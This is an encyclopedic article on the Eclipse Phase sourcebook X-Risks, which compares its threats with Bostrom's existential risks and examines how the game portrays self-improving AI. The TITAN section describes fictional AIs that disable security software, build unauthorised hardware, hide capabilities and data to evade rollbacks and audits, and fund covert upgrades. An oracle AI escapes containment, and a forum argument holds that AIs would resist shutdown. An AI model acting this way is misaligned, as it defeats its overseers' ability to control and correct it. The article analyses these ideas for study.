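# Eclipse Phase: X-Risks, a role-playing sourcebook on extinction threats and self-improving AI

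## The game, the 2016 sourcebook and the ideas it assumes

*X-Risks* is a supplement to Eclipse Phase, a science-fiction role-playing game about the survivors of a war against superintelligent machines. Posthuman Studios, which the game's designers own and run, released it in 2016. The title is short for "existential risks", a philosopher's term for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Part of the book is a catalogue of monsters and machines for players to fight. The rest surveys what could wipe out humanity in the game's future, including AIs that improved themselves beyond anyone's control.

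A tabletop role-playing game is a conversation governed by rules, in which each player takes the part of one character. Another participant, the gamemaster, describes the world, speaks for everybody else in it and interprets the rules. When a character attempts something that might fail, a dice roll determines whether it succeeds. Eclipse Phase uses percentile dice, so a character with a skill of 60 succeeds on roughly six rolls in ten. A story can last an evening or several years, and although publishers sell ready-made plots, many gamemasters write their own, as SF Encyclopedia's *Role Playing Game* notes. A sourcebook gives them places, history, enemies and the accompanying game statistics to build stories from. They can use whatever parts they find useful and overrule any of it.

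### The setting

Rob Boyle and Brian Cross, who had both worked on the cyberpunk game Shadowrun, created Eclipse Phase, whose first rulebook came out in 2009. The name is a virology term for the interval between a virus infecting a cell and appearing there, according to Motherboard's interview with Boyle. SF Encyclopedia's *Eclipse Phase* traces the setting to early twenty-first-century novels by Charles Stross, Greg Egan, Alastair Reynolds and others, who stay within the broad limits of known science and explore its social consequences as far as possible.

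The most important technology in this future is the ability to store minds as software. In the game, a mind is called an "ego" and a body a "morph", which may be a genetically modified human body, a robot shell, or a program with no physical form. A character who dies is restored from a backup, and a character can also make a fork, which is a full or reduced copy of the mind. One person's death is therefore a fairly small loss. The remaining fear is of losing everybody at once, backups included, which partly explains why a game like this is about extinction.

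Humanity has already come close to extinction when play begins, ten years after the Fall, a war with the TITANs, American military and surveillance AIs that became superintelligent. The second-edition introduction to Eclipse Phase, published in 2019, puts the losses at 95% of the population, many of them people whom the TITANs uploaded by force before disappearing. Earth is in ruins and full of machines. The survivors live on the Moon and Mars, in balloon cities above Venus, and in hollowed asteroids and orbiting habitats. Many escaped as minds without bodies and now sell their labour to pay for a cheap synthetic one. Corporations dominate the inner solar system, while anarchists and socialists run much of the outer system. The TITANs also left behind wormhole gates that lead to planets around other stars. Posthuman Studios' *The Roleplaying Game Of Transhuman Survival*, a summary for newcomers,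 adds that an alien virus had infected the AIs.

"Transhumanity" is the game's name for the survivors, who include unaltered and altered humans, animals raised to human intelligence, and AIs with minds roughly like ours. Players may run criminals or explorers, but by default they work for Firewall, a secret organisation that exists to prevent transhumanity's extinction. According to a second-edition Eclipse Phase briefing for recruits, most members are sentinels, people with particular skills whom Firewall calls up when it needs them. They work in small cells. A full-time member called a proxy coordinates each cell, and groups of proxies, called servers, each manage several cells. This structure is convenient for a gamemaster because it gives four or five very different characters a reason to work together and someone to send them on dangerous missions.

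### Five terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk in a 2002 paper as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as quoted in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*. People tend to forget the second half of the definition. In *Extinction scenarios*, on the game's own forum, a poster called Arenamontanus gave the good example of a permanent surveillance state that covers every colony and can edit dissent out of people's minds. Everyone would survive, but their future would be lost. Usage in the game is looser than Bostrom's. According to Eclipse Phase's *X-Risks*, a chapter of the second edition that shares the 2016 book's title, Firewall also deals with threats to the population of a single planet or habitat, which would be catastrophic but not existential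 in Bostrom's sense.

A seed AI is an AI built to improve its own design, so that each version can make a better one. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, popularized the term "seed AI" around 2000. The statistician I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

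Whether there would be an explosion depends on how much each round of self-improvement adds. If every round adds 10% to the system's current ability, after fifty rounds it is about 117 times as able as at the start. If the first round doubles its ability but each later round adds only half as much as the one before, the total never reaches three times the starting level. Good's argument alone is not enough to tell which case is the real one. In Eclipse Phase, the explosion is part of the game's history.

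The glossary of Eclipse Phase's second edition defines an AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI whose mental faculties and capacity to learn equal a human's. It distinguishes AGIs from limited AIs, which specialise and lack the full human range. An ASI (artificial superintelligence) is an AI far beyond human ability. AGIs count as part of transhumanity and need protecting like anyone else. Not all ASIs are enemies either. Eclipse Phase's *The Prometheans* describes a group of at least moderately friendly ASIs that secretly help Firewall.

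### What the creators think

*Brian Cross Bio*, on the publisher's site, describes Cross as a graduate student finishing a dissertation, with a personal and professional interest in what accelerating technology does to people. He doubted that "the singularity" would happen "on time (January 1, 2050, right?)". The term refers to the moment when technological change, usually driven by self-improving machines, outruns human prediction. His joke about the date doesn't show whether he thought the singularity was possible at all. He did think that emerging technologies offered the best chance in a long while to make the world more egalitarian.

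In *Eclipse Phase Contributor Bio*, Boyle calls himself an anarchist and a transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to go beyond present human limits). He hopes accelerating technology will empower people and counter oppression, and says he plans to live forever. His favorite thing about the game is its "simultaneously cautious but hopeful" future, in which transhumanity is close to disaster but has also defeated death.

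Boyle told Motherboard that when almost anyone can brew a plague at home, a society can try to restrict the technology, "which never works", or it can give the technology to everybody, educate them and keep them networked, so that the rest can cooperate quickly against one bad actor. He favoured the second option. It requires defenders to identify a new plague and respond faster than it spreads, and he offered no reason to expect that they would. "Never" is also too strong, since controls on nuclear material have at least slowed the spread of the bomb. But his worry that the alternative is a permanent security state is a serious one, and the game's politics are partly an argument about how to survive dangerous inventions.

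The game's makers also followed people who studied these dangers professionally. In November 2008 a post in Posthuman Studios' *EotW* (2009), a blog series whose initials stand for "End of the Week, End of the World", directed readers to live notes from a conference on global catastrophic risks where Yudkowsky was speaking, and remarked that Firewall would be interested in this sort of thing. Boyle (2011), in *Five for the Future 03-03-11*, included among the week's links the "paperclipper", the stock example of an AI that pursues a trivial goal, making paperclips, until it has used up everything else. Anders Sandberg reviewed the game at Posthuman Studios' request. He had held a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute since 2007, according to University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg*, and would lead a research programme on existential risk in Gothenburg in 2017. He also wrote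 *The Black Spot* for the game, which gives gamemasters a treasure hunt that may end in dark revelations about the lead-up to the Fall. The blog posts are at least five years older than *X-Risks*, so they are better evidence of what the designers were reading than of where any particular page came from.

### The book

Posthuman Studios released the electronic edition on 29 June 2016, while the print edition was still at the printers. Printed copies were on sale at that year's Gen Con, a games convention in Indianapolis where the company had a booth (Posthuman Studios, 2016). Later that year the company offered the book to distributors and shops as "the sourcebook of existential threats" in *Posthuman Now Handling Own Distributor Sales*. *Firewall* (Boyle, Dean and colleagues, 2015), which is easy to confuse with this book, is a separate volume from a year earlier that covers the history and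 factions of the organisation it is named after.

According to its catalogue record, Posthuman Studios' *X-Risks* (2016) is a 192-page full-colour hardcover priced at $49.99 and also sold as a PDF. Mark Molnar's cover, based on the publisher's idea, shows a swarm of nanomachines taking a moon apart. The publisher sold the creature art separately, for gamemasters to show at the table, and issued three pieces of music to go with the book.

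The text has a Creative Commons BY-NC-SA licence, so anyone may copy and rework it if they credit the publisher, do not sell the result and share it under the same terms. Boyle links to free PDFs of the game from his own site and encourages visitors to share them. The publisher earns its income from these books but also gives them away, which fits what Boyle says about blueprints circulating freely in the game's outer system.

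Posthuman Studios' *X-Risks* lists more than 60 creatures and machines and grades them by challenge level, or how hard they are to beat. (The retailer Paizo's *Eclipse Phase* page says 50, perhaps from an earlier announcement.) The book gives longer treatment to the TITANs; the exsurgent virus, an alien infection of bodies, minds and software; the exhumans, who are posthuman extremists; and the Factors, amoeba-like aliens who come to trade. It also includes new strains of the virus, new "psi sleights" (psychic powers), alien fungi, and traps for "high-tech dungeon crawls", in which characters explore a dangerous enclosed site room by room.

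Creature entries are compact. A typical example from the second edition is the entry for the fetch in Eclipse Phase's *TITAN Machines & Minions*. The fetch is a fork of a TITAN, cut down so that it can move through human computer networks and bodies. Its entry starts with a threat level ("Ultraviolet"), the places where characters may meet it and the number likely to appear, which is one. The entry then describes its motives. It serves the TITANs' interests, usually by managing a long project that its parent did not handle in person. A gamemaster can run an encounter from this information with very little preparation.

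### Narrators who guess

The survey of threats instead takes the form of reports and chat logs that Firewall's staff address to colleagues. Chuck's Eclipse Phase Wiki, a fan site, has a long set of these documents. Their main headings match the four hostile groups in the publisher's description of *X-Risks*, but the wiki does not name the book it copies, so any wording quoted from these documents comes from the wiki's copy.

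An overview posted by a staff member with the codename Cacophonous names four major threats and several lesser ones. In the chat log that follows, a Firewall scanner, whose job is to watch for new dangers, is back from an operation that lasted over a year and asks a colleague what is new. Much of the answer is rumour. Firewall has heard of a superintelligence modelled on octopus brains, but the colleague suspects a criminal group is spreading the story to look frightening. A corporation may have found the stored minds of some of the people who built the TITANs, but the report is "shaky" and could be a rival agency's trick. The two disagree about people who deny that the Fall happened as everyone remembers it. The scanner thinks they are harmless idiots. The colleague replies that most deniers hold a subtler view, that corporations staged the massacre, and reports that a man missing since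 the Fall has turned up leading a group of them. By the end both are considering the theory that the virus itself is making people disbelieve in it, though they have no proof and the theory would explain almost anything.

The same happens in a drier document, an encyclopedia entry on "post-apocalyptic stress syndrome", a trauma that survivors of the Fall pass on to their children. Some experts in the game's world dismiss the diagnosis as a political weapon, therapists think they can treat it easily, and a few people who study existential threats rank it as the primary one. No one settles the disagreement. In the report on the TITANs in Chuck's Eclipse Phase Wiki, Cacophonous begins by warning colleagues against the media's picture of a single demon-like mind and reminds them that "the map is not the territory".

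The possibility that a report is wrong helps gamemasters, because players who have read it still don't know what they will face. In the forum thread *Titterings of the TITANS*, Boyle wrote that the core rulebook gives "our take on the real story behind the Fall" but leaves some options open for each gamemaster to settle. Creature statistics are more reliable, since they apply unless the gamemaster changes them. The uncertainty is a nuisance, though, for anyone reading the book for its ideas about AI. A Firewall report gives the beliefs of a frightened and partisan member of a conspiracy. Those beliefs may not be true even inside the game, and they are weak evidence of what Boyle or Cross thinks about real machines.

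### Reception and afterlife

Little of the book's reception is on record. The core game won the Origins Award for the best role-playing game of 2009. The record for *X-Risks* is mainly on Goodreads, where 21 people have given it an average of about 4.2 stars (eight gave five stars, ten gave four and three gave three). The site dates publication to 29 July 2016, a month after the publisher's date. Eric Brooke called it a good book for expanding one's thinking about how the human race could be wiped out. A gamemaster named Alex, writing in March 2017, found ideas in it for more than one adventure and wished that the game had more of this and less of its "often bland and uninspired political intrigues". The ratings are few, and they come mostly from people who already liked the game enough to buy a supplement.

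The second edition of the game followed in 2019. Cannibal Halfling Gaming's *Eclipse Phase Second Edition Review* (2019) praised the setting as one of the best in science-fiction role-playing, called the first edition's rules dense and hard to work with, and welcomed the second edition's streamlined rules. Posthuman Studios advises buyers that most of the 2016 book's setting material still fits the new edition, but gamemasters have to convert some of the rest, especially the statistics for creatures and machines.

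## The book's list of threats beside Bostrom's existential risks

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that defined existential risk, is mostly a list of nineteen ways humanity's future could go permanently wrong. It also allows for others that nobody had thought of yet.

Bostrom compares disasters by their scope, meaning how many people they affect, and their intensity, meaning how badly. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity is either endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal. A terminal disaster doesn't have to involve death. A life sentence in prison is terminal for the prisoner because it permanently ruins any chance of the life that person wanted. For a whole species, a terminal disaster is either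 extinction or a drastic, permanent loss of potential. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible, but he counts it as endurable because humanity could recover.

Bostrom then sorts existential risks into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. Somebody might release self-replicating nanomachines that eat the biosphere, or programmers might give a superintelligence the wrong goal. He imagines a machine told to solve a mathematical problem that turns the solar system into a giant computer to do it, killing the person who asked. In a crunch, people survive but never become posthuman, his word for beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours. After a collapse, survivors might find that earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal and ores. Or a world government might stop technological progress and use surveillance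 to stay in power forever.

In a shriek, posthumans arrive, but in a narrow and poor version of what was possible. One uploaded mind might improve itself fast enough to impose its preferences on everyone else, or a small group might do the same through the first superintelligence. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization develops but gradually loses nearly everything worth having, perhaps because competition favours those who do without it, or because better-armed aliens conquer one region after another.

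Of Bostrom's categories, only bangs are bad by almost anyone's values. A contented humanity that permanently chose not to alter itself would count as a crunch, and a reader who sees nothing wrong with staying human will not accept that classification. The transhumanists who made Eclipse Phase had less reason to object to it. Bostrom admits a similar difficulty with shrieks, since nobody can identify one without first knowing what is desirable.

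Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, and offered the ranking as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. In his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%.

### The game's eleven categories

Posthuman Studios sorts the game's threats into eleven categories in the second edition's *X-Risks* chapter. Eclipse Phase (2016) advertised the earlier book as having information on extinction threats "from AIs and aliens to nanoplagues and wormholes", so the book and the chapter overlap, but the book's headings may have been different. The table lists the eleven categories beside the nearest items in Bostrom's paper.

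| Category in the second edition | What it includes | Nearest item in Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Alien conflict | War with the Factors; a bad first contact through a wormhole gate | Conquest by aliens (whimper) |
| Astronomical events | Gamma-ray bursts, solar flares, comets, asteroids that someone has steered off course | Asteroid or comet impact (bang) |
| Economic disruptions | Shortages, broken supply lines, mass strikes | Resource depletion (crunch), in part |
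| Infectious agents | The exsurgent virus and other biological or nanotechnological plagues | Engineered and natural disease (bangs) |
| Intelligence amplification | New ASIs, self-enhancing exhumans, group minds | Flawed superintelligence (bang or shriek); runaway upload (shriek) |
| Mega-engineering | Planet-sized machines that TITANs or aliens built | None |
| Memetics | Racist and xenophobic ideologies, psychological warfare | A repressive movement in power (crunch or shriek), in part |
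| Mental subversion | Hacked minds, sleeper agents | None |
| Nanotechnology and swarms | Self-replicating swarms that dissolve cities | Deliberate or accidental misuse of nanotechnology (bangs) |
| Political threats | War between factions, coups, arms smuggling | Nuclear war (bang); repressive world regime (shriek) |
| Unforeseen threats | Failed physics experiments, changes in physical law, dangers nobody recognises | "Something unforeseen" (all four classes); physics disasters (bang) |

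The two lists overlap most on superintelligence, nanotechnology and disease, and both include unforeseen threats. In both, a superintelligence might endanger people without hating them. Posthuman Studios suggests that the next ASI might have no interest in people except as raw material for some project, much like Bostrom's mathematical machine.

Bostrom groups threats by how the future ends, while the game groups them by cause. Superintelligence therefore appears in more than one of Bostrom's classes, since it can kill everyone or rule them badly. Grouping by cause is more useful to a gamemaster because players can do something about a cause. Several entries include suggested missions, such as intercepting an antimatter missile, sabotaging a giant machine, or finding the first person infected in an outbreak before it spreads.

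The chapter leaves out most of Bostrom's threats that have no culprit or deadline. It has no entry for his third-ranked bang, that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off, or for his evolutionary whimper. Both appear in *Extinction scenarios*, the forum thread that Arenamontanus began with thirteen items of his own. Arenamontanus was almost certainly the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg. He gave no real name in the thread, but he wrote of "our existential risk research" and referred readers to a post on Sandberg's blog, Andart, for his doubts about one theory of why we have met no aliens.

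He observed that the people of Eclipse Phase would find the simulation argument far easier to believe than we do, since many of them are software and already live in simulated worlds. The evolutionary threat suits the setting just as well. If half of a population of software minds spends everything it has on copying itself and grows 10% a year, while the other half also spends something on music and grows 5%, the copiers will outnumber the music lovers by about a hundred to one after a century, without attacking anyone. Bostrom notes that secure property rights would soften this. The music lovers would shrink as a share of the total but could keep what they own, and they would face extinction only if the copiers could also take their resources. Arenamontanus described the worst case, in which transhumanity survives but consciousness, joy and beauty all disappear, an outcome that a team of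 four armed agents could do little to prevent.

Bostrom used the term "good-story bias" for people's tendency to judge which futures are plausible partly from films and novels, and so to overrate those that make good plots. His example was human heroes fighting off monsters or robot warriors. Sudden extinction without warning might be much more likely, but it would be dull to watch or play. The space a threat gets in a game's catalogue is therefore poor evidence of its real probability.

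### Threats to a scattered population

Some of the differences arise because people in the game live across the solar system. A large asteroid could kill a species confined to one planet, but not one spread this widely. If ten settlements each faced an independent one-in-two chance of destruction, the chance of losing all ten would be about one in a thousand. Arenamontanus therefore demoted supervolcanoes, climate extremes and asteroid impacts to local problems. He thought the game's civilization was in some ways safer than ours, and called our confinement to a single planet "frightening", but he doubted that most of the colonies were large enough to survive alone.

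The calculation works only if the disasters are independent. An enemy that travels between settlements, or is already inside them, removes most of the protection, and the game's more original entries describe such enemies. In mental subversion, someone rewrites people's minds and turns them against their neighbours. Posthuman Studios says that sleeper agents from the Fall are probably still living among friends and relatives who suspect nothing, and that vetting everybody is impossible. Bostrom mentions mind control only as something a world government might use against rebels, but it is a threat in its own right in a setting where most minds are software or have a software backup.

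Bostrom thought humanity was very unlikely to meet aliens any time soon. He called alien conquest a whimper because he pictured it happening to an intergalactic civilization, which would take a long time to conquer. In the game, transhumanity is small and the alien Factors already know where it lives, so the same event could be a bang.

The most political entry covers economic threats. Habitats that depend on trade for water or rare elements could starve if supplies stopped. Posthuman Studios adds that the autonomists, the anarchists and socialists of the outer system, might call "hypercapitalism" an x-risk because it relies on endless growth and concentrates wealth in few hands. To meet Bostrom's definition, they would have to show that the system leads to extinction or that nothing can ever replace it. Exploitation can be a very serious wrong without meeting either condition.

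Another forum poster objected that economies move in cycles and that a permanent slump was not believable. Arenamontanus replied with an argument he imagined a corporate economist making, which blames the outer system's reputation economies, where people gain standing instead of money. Inventors there earn less, the economist would say, so those societies rely on ideas from places that protect intellectual property, until those places decline too. The reputation economies also control weapons poorly, and damage from accidents and attacks cancels any remaining growth. Such permanent stagnation would be a crunch. The argument assumes that people invent much less when they don't own their ideas, which the autonomists would deny.

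The single-habitat threats that Firewall also handles are local and terminal in Bostrom's scheme. He puts a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan in the same category, since it might be terminal for the cities it hit but would not end humanity's prospects. Firewall still has good reason to handle small outbreaks. A plague can consume a habitat within hours, and some strains might be able to spread through the whole solar system, so by the time an outbreak was clearly an existential threat, it would probably be too late to stop.

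### Does the Fall meet the definition?

The Fall killed about 95% of people, more than the 80 to 90% that Arenamontanus thought a full-scale nuclear war and the resulting nuclear winter would kill in our world. The disaster was global, but some people survived, and according to SF Encyclopedia they have since built new economies and societies. Because intelligent life continues, the Fall would count as existential only if it drastically and permanently reduced that life's potential.

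When play begins, no one in the game can know whether the Fall was an existential catastrophe, because that depends on whether humanity recovers, not only on how many people died. A population that has lost 95% of its members must grow twentyfold to recover. At 1% a year that takes about 300 years, a short time for a species. If the survivors do recover, the Fall belongs with the global disasters that Bostrom calls endurable, even if Earth stays a ruin, because his definition concerns the potential of life that came from Earth and doesn't require anyone to live there. If they die out in colonies too small to last, the Fall will have been an existential catastrophe that took a few generations to finish.

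The war was still an existential risk while it lasted. Bostrom applies the term to dangers that people have reason to fear given what they know at the time. He counts the first atomic bomb test because some of those involved worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists later established that it could not. A war against superintelligent machines that might have killed everyone qualifies far more easily, regardless of its outcome.

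The deaths themselves could also be considered the permanent loss. Bostrom considers the view that a good posthuman future should include as many as possible of the people alive now. On that view, a disaster that killed nearly all of them would be a shriek, however well their successors did. He says the view raises a deep problem about value and leaves it unresolved. Eclipse Phase complicates the problem because the TITANs took millions of uploaded minds with them when they left. A stored mind can live again, so whether that part of the loss is permanent may depend on what the TITANs did with their captives.

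### Sandberg's adventures

Eclipse Phase links to five free adventures credited to Sandberg: *Think Before Asking*, *Lurking in Every Flower*, *Indigo Latitude*, *The Black Spot* and *Armstrong's Gold*. The same page has his table of distances in the solar system, extra rules for brain damage, and a map of Mars for Google Earth. It lists all of this as fan-created material, so none of it was commissioned for the published line. Eclipse Phase's *EP1 Resources*, a later version of the page, singles out his site, Path of Totality, for its "massive collection" of adventures and ideas.

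*Think Before Asking*, from 2010, is about a real question in AI safety, whether a superintelligence built only to answer questions would be safe. Researchers call such a system an oracle. In Sandberg's story, a minor lunar company called Naos is losing business to newer Martian firms. One of its senior researchers has long wanted to build an oracle from a seed AI, which would be highly illegal. Earlier attempts on Earth failed, but he argues convincingly that newer techniques will work, and the possible profits are enormous. The directors agree to a secret project on a remote moon of Saturn.

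The oracle works out that its tests are all parts of one larger question that nobody has asked it. It escapes, scans the researchers' brains to find the question, and concludes that they want to know whether anyone can make a safe oracle. It reports "No", then waits in the ruins for the next question. Firewall sends the players to trace a smuggled weapon, and the trail leads them to the moon, where asking the oracle a question could be dangerous.

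The story is good because the oracle never turns against its purpose. Its makers wanted a machine that would answer truthfully and not act in the world, but finding a true answer can require action, and this machine was able to act. Bostrom's mathematical machine goes wrong in a similar way. However, the oracle's "No" is a stronger claim than the events support. One escape shows that this design was unsafe, but a safer design might still be possible. Naos also had commercial reasons to believe its researcher's arguments, so the story is as much about how a company persuades itself to run a dangerous experiment as about whether the experiment could work.

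### Did the book borrow from Bostrom?

Sandberg, one of the researchers connected with the game, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded and directed. Eclipse Phase's reading links include the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risks; the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky co-founded; and the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom's paper lists as a work by him and others.

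One of the game's writers probably also read a short account of Bostrom's idea. In the *Extinction scenarios* thread, Arenamontanus explained that Bostrom thought permanently lost potential was almost as bad as extinction. Jack Graham, whom the Eclipse Phase core rulebook credits as a writer and designer, wrote the next post. He took up a different point, about forks, and suggested that if a few people copied themselves until they crowded out everyone else, the loss of mental variety would leave transhumanity more vulnerable to attacks on the mind. The thread links to a blog post from April 2010, so the exchange took place after that, quite possibly years before *X-Risks*.

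None of this shows that *X-Risks* drew on the 2002 paper. The core rulebook has a full page of references, with an acknowledgement that the game "borrows liberally from many sources". The non-fiction listed there includes Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and James Hughes's *Citizen Cyborg*, but nothing by Bostrom. That list is several years older than *X-Risks*, which could have had other sources. Boyle lists *X-Risks* among the works he contributed to but doesn't say what he did on it. A credit or reading list in the 2016 book would be much better evidence.

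The two lists of threats may also resemble each other because they share sources. Bostrom's references and the rulebook's both include K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and David Brin's *The Transparent Society*. Bostrom cites Drexler repeatedly on self-replicating machines, so the game's designers could have found that danger in Drexler without reading Bostrom. The second edition's chapter also omits simulation shutdown and the four classes, the parts of the paper that would be hardest to come up with independently.

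## The TITANs: how the book portrays self-improving AI

The TITANs came closer than any other threat in the game to wiping out transhumanity. Much of Cacophonous's report on them, in Chuck's Eclipse Phase Wiki, is the history of a government computer project that went wrong. Cacophonous blames people for the war, saying that defence contractors helped create the danger, officials ignored warnings and silenced whistle-blowers, and the powerful now find it convenient to treat the Fall as an act of God.

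### Surveillance on a budget

TITAN stands for Total Information Tactical Awareness Network. After the war on terror of the early twenty-first century, American security agencies and their contractors came to treat nearly everything as a possible threat, from suicide bombings to cybercrime. Officials classed activism on social media as propaganda for hostile states. The agencies connected financial, medical, communications and transport networks to their monitoring systems, and collected more data than thousands of staff and their AGI assistants could analyse. They wanted the TITANs to analyse it instead.

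As far as Cacophonous can tell, contractors told purchasing committees that a self-improving AI, one able to program itself to work faster, would save them the cost of programmers. In this account, nobody sets out to build a superintelligence. Firewall has only a handful of memos as evidence, because the people behind the project hid or destroyed as much as they could during the Fall.

The Americans gave each TITAN a single task. One looked for suspicious financial transactions, and another watched the medical system for signs of a biological attack. At least two tracked illegal nanotechnology weapons, and Firewall doesn't know why anyone wanted two. Five clusters of machines monitored and forecast the financial system, and their builders kept them separate for security. Firewall strongly suspects that the five merged anyway into one TITAN, which it calls Theia.

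The game's designers had pictured something like this from the start. In 2009 *Humanity Plus* magazine asked writers and AI researchers whether events like those in the Terminator films were possible. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel said they might be, if someone built a global computer security system and deliberately made it intelligent, autonomous and creative enough to handle complex threats. He didn't expect a narrow security program to develop general intelligence and initiative spontaneously, but he thought an AGI security system might, and that the boundary between the two could blur. Posthuman Studios quoted his answer that May and remarked that he "essentially nails the idea we had with the TITANs". This is better evidence of the designers' intentions than anything Cacophonous says, though it doesn't show how likely they thought such an outcome was in real life.

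### The X-1 audit

Firewall's best source on the early TITANs is a mid-level analyst at the National Security Agency who traded files for favours. The files concern X-1, one of the first TITANs, which Firewall later named Cronus. X-1's job was to devise strategies against rival countries' AI strategists, because humans couldn't think fast enough to keep up.

Years before the Fall, X-1 concluded that the agency had not given it enough data about the Chinese military's superintelligence program. It disabled or weakened security software to get onto the open mesh, the game's internet, and tried to hack the Chinese servers. It also used an on-site fabricator to make a wireless interface that would let it reach a private network normally closed to it, and reassigned a maintenance robot to install the part. Staff detected and stopped it after about 22 minutes, then restored an earlier version of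 the code and patched the holes.

X-1 broke its standing orders so it could do its assigned job better. Players of the game have disagreed about whether an AI would behave like this. In *AI motivations*, a thread on the game's forum, Pop Rivett argued that an AI wouldn't resist being switched off unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. A poster called Cray replied that almost any task gives an AI a reason to preserve itself. A weather AI that picks up malware can't issue tornado warnings, so it will learn to avoid malware. Another poster added that such an AI would still sacrifice itself if the job required it. Cray's reasoning also applies to access and equipment, which make almost any intelligence-gathering job easier. The oracle in Sandberg's *Think Before Asking* (2010) escapes for much the same reason.

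The official who reported on the audit called the incident the sort of emergent behaviour one should expect from TITAN, and asked for new safety protocols. A congressional hearing was coming up, and some members wanted to spend the money elsewhere. A manager rejected the protocols an analyst proposed. Judging by the reply, the analyst had suggested disconnecting TITAN from the mesh and having couriers carry data in and out on hard drives. The manager objected that TITAN's analysis depended on live data, which is a fair point. The manager also objected that couriers would suggest "we do not trust TITAN on a fundamental level", and that critics in Congress would use this. But X-1 had just switched off the agency's own security software, so distrust was the right response. The manager would accept rollbacks and code audits if they didn't interfere with daily operation, and meanwhile planned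 to run TITAN in more data centers.

The manager was also reassured that the five other clusters in the data center were operating normally and that X-1 had not told them how to upgrade themselves, but this is reassuring only if the staff would have noticed a problem. Firewall's theory is that X-1 hid data elsewhere in the NSA's systems before the rollback, later retrieved it, learned to upgrade itself without attracting attention, and taught the other clusters, which became separate TITANs. Cacophonous admits that this is a theory, but it relies on two real weaknesses in the official response. A rollback removes only the changes stored in the code it replaces, and an audit that catches conspicuous upgrades will miss inconspicuous ones.

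### From X-1 to superintelligence

Cacophonous writes that the TITANs' growth was "sudden and exponential" and that they hid their full abilities for years, until they went to war. Firewall probably could not have known that the growth was sudden. If the TITANs concealed it, nobody outside was measuring it, and a slow rise discovered late would also look sudden.

Theia's profile gives more detail on how the TITANs might have grown. Firewall suspects that Theia laundered billions or even trillions of credits through the financial system it was supposed to monitor. Front companies then built factories and data centers where the TITANs could hide unauthorised upgrades from the government. Early in the Fall, investigators from several corporations stumbled on part of this. They thought human thieves were moving money off Earth, and set traps in bank networks to catch them.

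None of this explains how a set of specialised systems, with built-in limits and people overseeing them, became so intelligent. Most people in the game's world assume it happened naturally as the systems grew. Others suspect a secret government plan to make seed AIs, alien interference, or a lone hacker who altered the code as a prank or to start a singularity. If the secret-plan theory is right, much of Cacophonous's story about careless cost-cutting is wrong.

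The TITANs' motives are just as obscure. They never contacted a government, ignored attempts to surrender, and stopped when they could have wiped out everyone left. The 2009 core rulebook gives gamemasters several explanations to choose from, which suit different campaigns but can't all be lessons about AI. Infighting or the alien virus may have destroyed the TITANs, other ASIs may have fought them to a standstill, or the strain of growing so intelligent so quickly may have driven them insane. They may also be dormant while some of them prepare to become something even greater.

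### A model of the same catastrophe

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2017), Barrett and Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, set out a real-world scheme in five steps. The paper appeared the year after *X-Risks*, so the book can't have borrowed from it, but it drew on older writing about AI risk that the game's designers could have known. The table compares the five steps with Cacophonous's account.

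| Step in the model | What happens in the game |
|---|---|
| Humans create a seed AI | Agencies buy self-improving software to save on programmers |
| It improves itself repeatedly and takes off | X-1 makes some early upgrades; the account skips most of what follows |
| The takeoff produces one or more ASIs | It produces many, with different aims |
| They gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough of a lead to take over the world | Together they overrun Earth, though other ASIs may have resisted them |
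| They use it to cause a global catastrophe | They kill or upload most of humanity, then leave |

Barrett and Baum also draw a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show which failures must combine to produce an accident. The catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence is achievable this way, someone builds the seed AI, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, the AI doesn't make its own goals safe, and nobody can deter it. They don't estimate probabilities, but if each condition had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the catastrophe would have about a 1.6% chance. At 90% each, it would have about a 53% chance. In the game these failures have a common cause, because the managers who refused to isolate TITAN were also responsible for keeping it "on task".

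The game's most interesting departure from the model is in the speed of takeoff. Barrett and Baum define a hard takeoff as one too fast for people to intervene, and a soft takeoff as one slow enough that they can. The TITANs took years, so there was time to intervene, but almost nobody knew there was anything to stop. A slow takeoff in secret is as hard to interrupt as a fast one. The paper includes deception among the ways an ASI might escape containment, and the game extends the idea to the whole period of growth.

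Theia is also a possible answer to an objection that Barrett and Baum raise. The objection is that a gradual takeoff of this kind is unlikely, because an AI that could get more hardware than its designers intended could probably seize most of the world's hardware at once. But Theia had to pay for new data centers and keep them secret, and both take time.

One safeguard the paper proposes is a review board that could stop risky projects or deny them funds. Barrett and Baum warn that such boards could misjudge the risk or miss secret projects. In the game, Congress had this role, and the project's managers decided what to tell it.

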